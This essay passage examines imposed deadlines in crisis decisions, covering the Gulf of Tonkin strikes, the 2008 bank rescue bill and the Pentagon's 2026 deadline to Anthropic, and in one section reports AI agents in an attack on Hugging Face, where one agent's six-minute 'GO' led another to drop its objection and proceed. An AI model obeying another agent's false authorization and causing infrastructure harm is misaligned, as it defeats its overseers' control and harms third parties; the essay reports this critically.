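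A deadline is especially suspicious when the leader hears only one side, because a leader who had an hour for supporters could have given ten minutes of it to an objector. In the hydrogen-bomb decision, for example, the military's paper reached Truman before the main opponent on his committee could answer it.

### The Gulf of Tonkin, August 1964

On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later, in bad weather, the *Maddox* and another destroyer reported a second attack. Within hours, President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam. The times below are approximate Washington times on 4 August.

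| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:00 a.m. | The Pentagon has reports that the ships are under attack |
| 1:30 p.m. | Captain John Herrick, who commands the two ships, urges a complete evaluation before any further action |
| Soon after 4:00 p.m. | Admiral Ulysses Grant Sharp, the Pacific commander, tells Defense Secretary Robert McNamara there is a slight chance that no attack took place |
| 5:20 p.m. | The Pentagon sends the order to strike |
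| 6:30 p.m. | The sun rises over the gulf |
| 11:35 p.m. | Johnson announces the strikes on television |

Herrick thought freak weather had affected the radar and overeager sonar operators had reported torpedoes that weren't there. Nobody on the *Maddox* had seen an enemy boat. Herrick still believed there had been an ambush at the start, and suggested an air search in daylight. Because of these doubts, McNamara asked Sharp for a definite answer, and Sharp soon said he was satisfied that the attack was real. Intercepted North Vietnamese messages seemed to confirm it. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, later concluded that there had been no attack that night and that the agency had misread and mishandled the intercepts.

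Johnson and his aides set the timetable. Waiting had real drawbacks, because the North Vietnamese boats might have scattered and the strikes might have looked less like a reply to the attack. But Johnson wanted to reach viewers before they went to bed, and he announced the strikes before the aircraft had reached their targets, so he can't have thought surprise was essential.

Officials also had an obvious way to gain time, which was to move the destroyers further out to sea and keep the bombers ready while other aircraft searched the water. Dawn came about an hour after the order to strike, and the first bombs fell around midday in Vietnam, so a search could have lasted several hours without delaying the strikes. Finding no wreckage wouldn't have proved that no boats had been there, but it would still have been better evidence than the sonar reports.

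In the spring, officials had privately drafted a congressional resolution authorising military action in Southeast Asia. Congress passed a version of it on 7 August, with no votes against in the House and two in the Senate. McNamara did not tell members about Herrick's message before the vote. William Fulbright, the senator who had steered the resolution through, later said he would have acted differently had he known about it.

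Misjudgement is the best explanation for the strikes, because McNamara and Sharp had tried to check the reports and appear to have believed the intercepts. The resolution looks more like opportunism, because the aircraft had already returned by the time Congress voted, so members could have waited weeks for a full evaluation. Johnson later used the resolution as authority for a much larger war.

### The bank rescue bill of 2008

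The panic of September 2008 was real. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on the 15th, and the next day a large money-market fund, which customers had considered as safe as a bank account, could no longer repay them in full. On the evening of Thursday the 18th, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke met congressional leaders. People at the meeting recalled Bernanke saying that without action there might be no economy by Monday.

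On Saturday the Treasury sent Congress a draft bill of about three pages. Paulson wanted authority to buy $700 billion of mortgage-related assets, and the draft barred courts and government agencies from reviewing his decisions.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 September | Congress receives the draft |
| 29 September | The House rejects a longer bill by 228 votes to 205, and the S&P 500 falls almost 9% |
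| 1 October | The Senate passes a revised bill |
| 3 October | The House passes it by 263 votes to 171, and President George W. Bush signs it |

The deadline came from the markets, but it was later than Monday. On Friday 19 September the Treasury guaranteed money-market funds, and the Federal Reserve began lending to help them repay customers. These stopgaps slowed the run and gave Congress more time. Bernanke's warning may therefore have been reasonable when he gave it but out of date a day later.

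Waiting still did harm. Washington Mutual failed on 25 September, and Wachovia, another big bank, had to seek a buyer. The drop in share prices on the 29th also hurt people who had no say in the vote, although some of the drop would probably have happened anyway.

In return, members of Congress greatly improved the bill. They released the money in stages, kept a chance to block the second half, created an inspector general and an oversight panel, and allowed courts to review the Treasury's decisions. They also let the Treasury buy other kinds of assets if financial stability required it. Within two weeks of the signing, Paulson announced that the Treasury would use this authority to buy up to $250 billion of bank shares, an approach many economists had preferred from the start.

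The ban on court review is the part of the draft that looks most like opportunism. Paulson could argue that lawsuits would delay urgent purchases, but Congress could limit court orders without abolishing review. He soon accepted changes, which suggests that he cared more about getting the money than about avoiding scrutiny. The Treasury also had time to consult earlier, since its staff had sketched a rescue plan in April. Paulson doubted that Congress would pass one before a crisis. He may have been right, but he could still have privately asked a few senior members what they would object to.

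Chatham House lists speed through concentrated authority, which "bypassed normal veto points", among the main features of the response in 2008. That fits the central banks better than it fits this bill. The House used its veto, and the revised bill became law four days later. (The delay also let senators add more than $100 billion of tax breaks, including one for makers of children's wooden arrows.)

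### The Pentagon's deadline to Anthropic

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic three days to drop its bans on military use of its AI model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. Most of the facts below come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which treats them as undisputed.

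The two sides had been discussing the conditions since the autumn of 2025. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei and demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" by 5:00 p.m. on Friday 27 February. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the military's contractors. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the conditions, even though designating the company a risk implied that Claude was a danger.

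According to Breaking Defense (2026), the department's spokesperson, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in either use but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. Amodei refused publicly on Thursday. At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and allowed six months to move Anthropic's services to another provider, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reports.

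Hegseth chose the deadline, and there is no sign that any military operation depended on it. The six-month handover shows that the department could manage with the old terms for a while. The department also kept negotiating after the deadline, and told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close". Amodei had offered more than once to help move the military to another supplier, which would have been an orderly way to gain time.

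The Pentagon feared that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and get people killed, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). That is a good reason to change the contract or the supplier within months, but it doesn't explain why the decision had to come on that Friday.

The other two tests favour the Pentagon. It had used the time before the deadline, when officials and Amodei exchanged e-mails and draft terms for almost three months. Hegseth had also heard the objection in person and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". The deadline therefore ended an argument the two sides had already had. Customers often end negotiations this way, and the California court accepted that the department could choose any supplier it liked.

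The government imposed the penalties without first giving Anthropic a chance to contest them. The California court ruled on 27 August that this was unlawful and that the government had shown no urgency that would justify it. But the department had also excluded Anthropic under a second law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that exclusion. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the judges accepted that no milder measure was available. They also found that the department had not followed the required procedures, but that this error was harmless.

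In April the same appeals court had refused to suspend the exclusion, citing an "active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November.

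### Six minutes between two AI agents

The six-minute deadline that one of OpenAI's agents gave another during the attack on Hugging Face was also imposed. The second agent had paused because, it wrote in its reasoning, it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". When the first agent posted "GO", the second went ahead, writing with apparent delight that "authorization" had arrived.

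Nothing outside the message board required an answer in six minutes, and waiting would have harmed nobody. The agent that posted "GO" also had no authority to give permission. The deadline and the supposed approval came together, so it is unclear which made the difference. In another exchange, an agent proposed e-mailing the owner of a dataset and asked the others to consent or veto, and one told it not to. So agents could stop one another, at least when somebody asked for objections.

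OpenAI says it is now training models to distrust unauthorised instructions. Staff who compare a model's advice with and without a deadline should also check whether the deadline makes the model drop a sound objection.

### When hearing an objection is worth the delay

Even when there is time to consult, waiting may do harm. A leader can compare the two with a simple rule. Let p be the chance that an objection changes the decision, L the loss avoided if it does, and D the cost of the delay. Consulting is worthwhile if

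p × L > D.

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent has broken into a payments company and is causing $500,000 of damage a minute. The chief executive wants to stop all payments for a day. Persuading her to stop only the affected payments would save the company and its customers $150 million. The first three rows of the table show her choices.

| Consultation | p | L | p × L | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
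| Ten-minute call to the head of operations | 10% | $150 million | $15 million | $5 million |
| 90-minute meeting | 25% | $150 million | $37.5 million | $45 million |
| 90-minute meeting after staff isolate some servers | 25% | $150 million | $37.5 million | $9 million |
| Two-week review of a national ban | 5% | $4 billion | $200 million | $42 million |

If her staff can first cut the damage to $100,000 a minute by isolating servers, the meeting is the best choice. Otherwise, she should make the call but not hold the meeting.

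The last row describes a slow crisis, in which a government has learned that a foreign AI model leaks business data and a minister wants to ban it from every company in the country. The leaks cost $3 million a day, so a two-week review would cost $42 million, while a mistaken ban would cost $4 billion. The review is worthwhile if the chance that it prevents a mistaken ban is just over 1 per cent or higher, so refusing it makes sense only if the minister is almost certain that it would not prevent one.

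The numbers in both examples are invented. In a real crisis, the chance that an objection will change the decision is the easiest number to get wrong, because a leader who is sure of the plan will put it at zero. Somebody other than the leader should estimate it, starting from the organisation's record. If late objections changed two of its last 20 big decisions, 10 per cent is a fair first guess.

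Objections can also make a decision worse. If advisers are as likely to talk a leader out of a good plan as a bad one, and the stakes are similar, consulting them has no expected benefit and any delay is a waste. The harm from delay may also jump. Waiting 30 minutes might do little harm, but waiting one minute more might mean losing control of a power network. The leader should then count the loss of the network as part of D for any consultation that would take longer than 30 minutes.

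### When objectors play for time

Leaders often point out that objectors use delay too. An official who dislikes a measure can keep asking for more studies until the chance to act has gone. A company that opposes new rules after an AI accident may need only a few months of consultation to avoid them, because public attention moves on, as Chatham House warns.

A leader can put similar questions to the objector, asking what fact they are waiting for, when they will know it, and what will protect people in the meantime. Herrick had good answers. He wanted to know whether there had been an attack, and aircraft could start searching at dawn. An objector who can't name a fact may be stalling, or may simply disagree about the goal. More evidence won't help in either case, so the leader can set aside a fixed time to hear the objection and then decide.

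A holding action can give one side what it wants. Someone who opposes a military strike, for example, may be happy to keep the bombers waiting indefinitely. The leader should therefore agree at the start when the holding action will end and who can extend it.

Motive is very hard to prove, though each side may be tempted to accuse the other of bad faith. Two courts examined the government's treatment of Anthropic on the same facts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The appeals court found that the exclusion it reviewed followed from Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term and had nothing to do with the company's public advocacy. The courts were applying different laws, but they had months and a written record, which an adviser in a crisis does not have. In the Tonkin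 case, the public could not read Hanyok's study of the intercepts until 2005.

Advisers can mostly answer the five tests on the day. Nobody disputes that Hegseth chose 5:00 p.m. on a Friday, and officials in 1964 could have looked up the time of sunrise in the gulf. An adviser can also ask which option will disappear at five o'clock without accusing the leader of lying, so a leader who has made an honest mistake can change course without embarrassment.

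A leader can answer falsely, or exaggerate a danger that nobody else in the room understands. A note-taker should therefore write down the answers and who supplied each estimate, which takes a few minutes. If the leader says a rival's model will be running by Monday, a reviewer can check on Tuesday whether it was.
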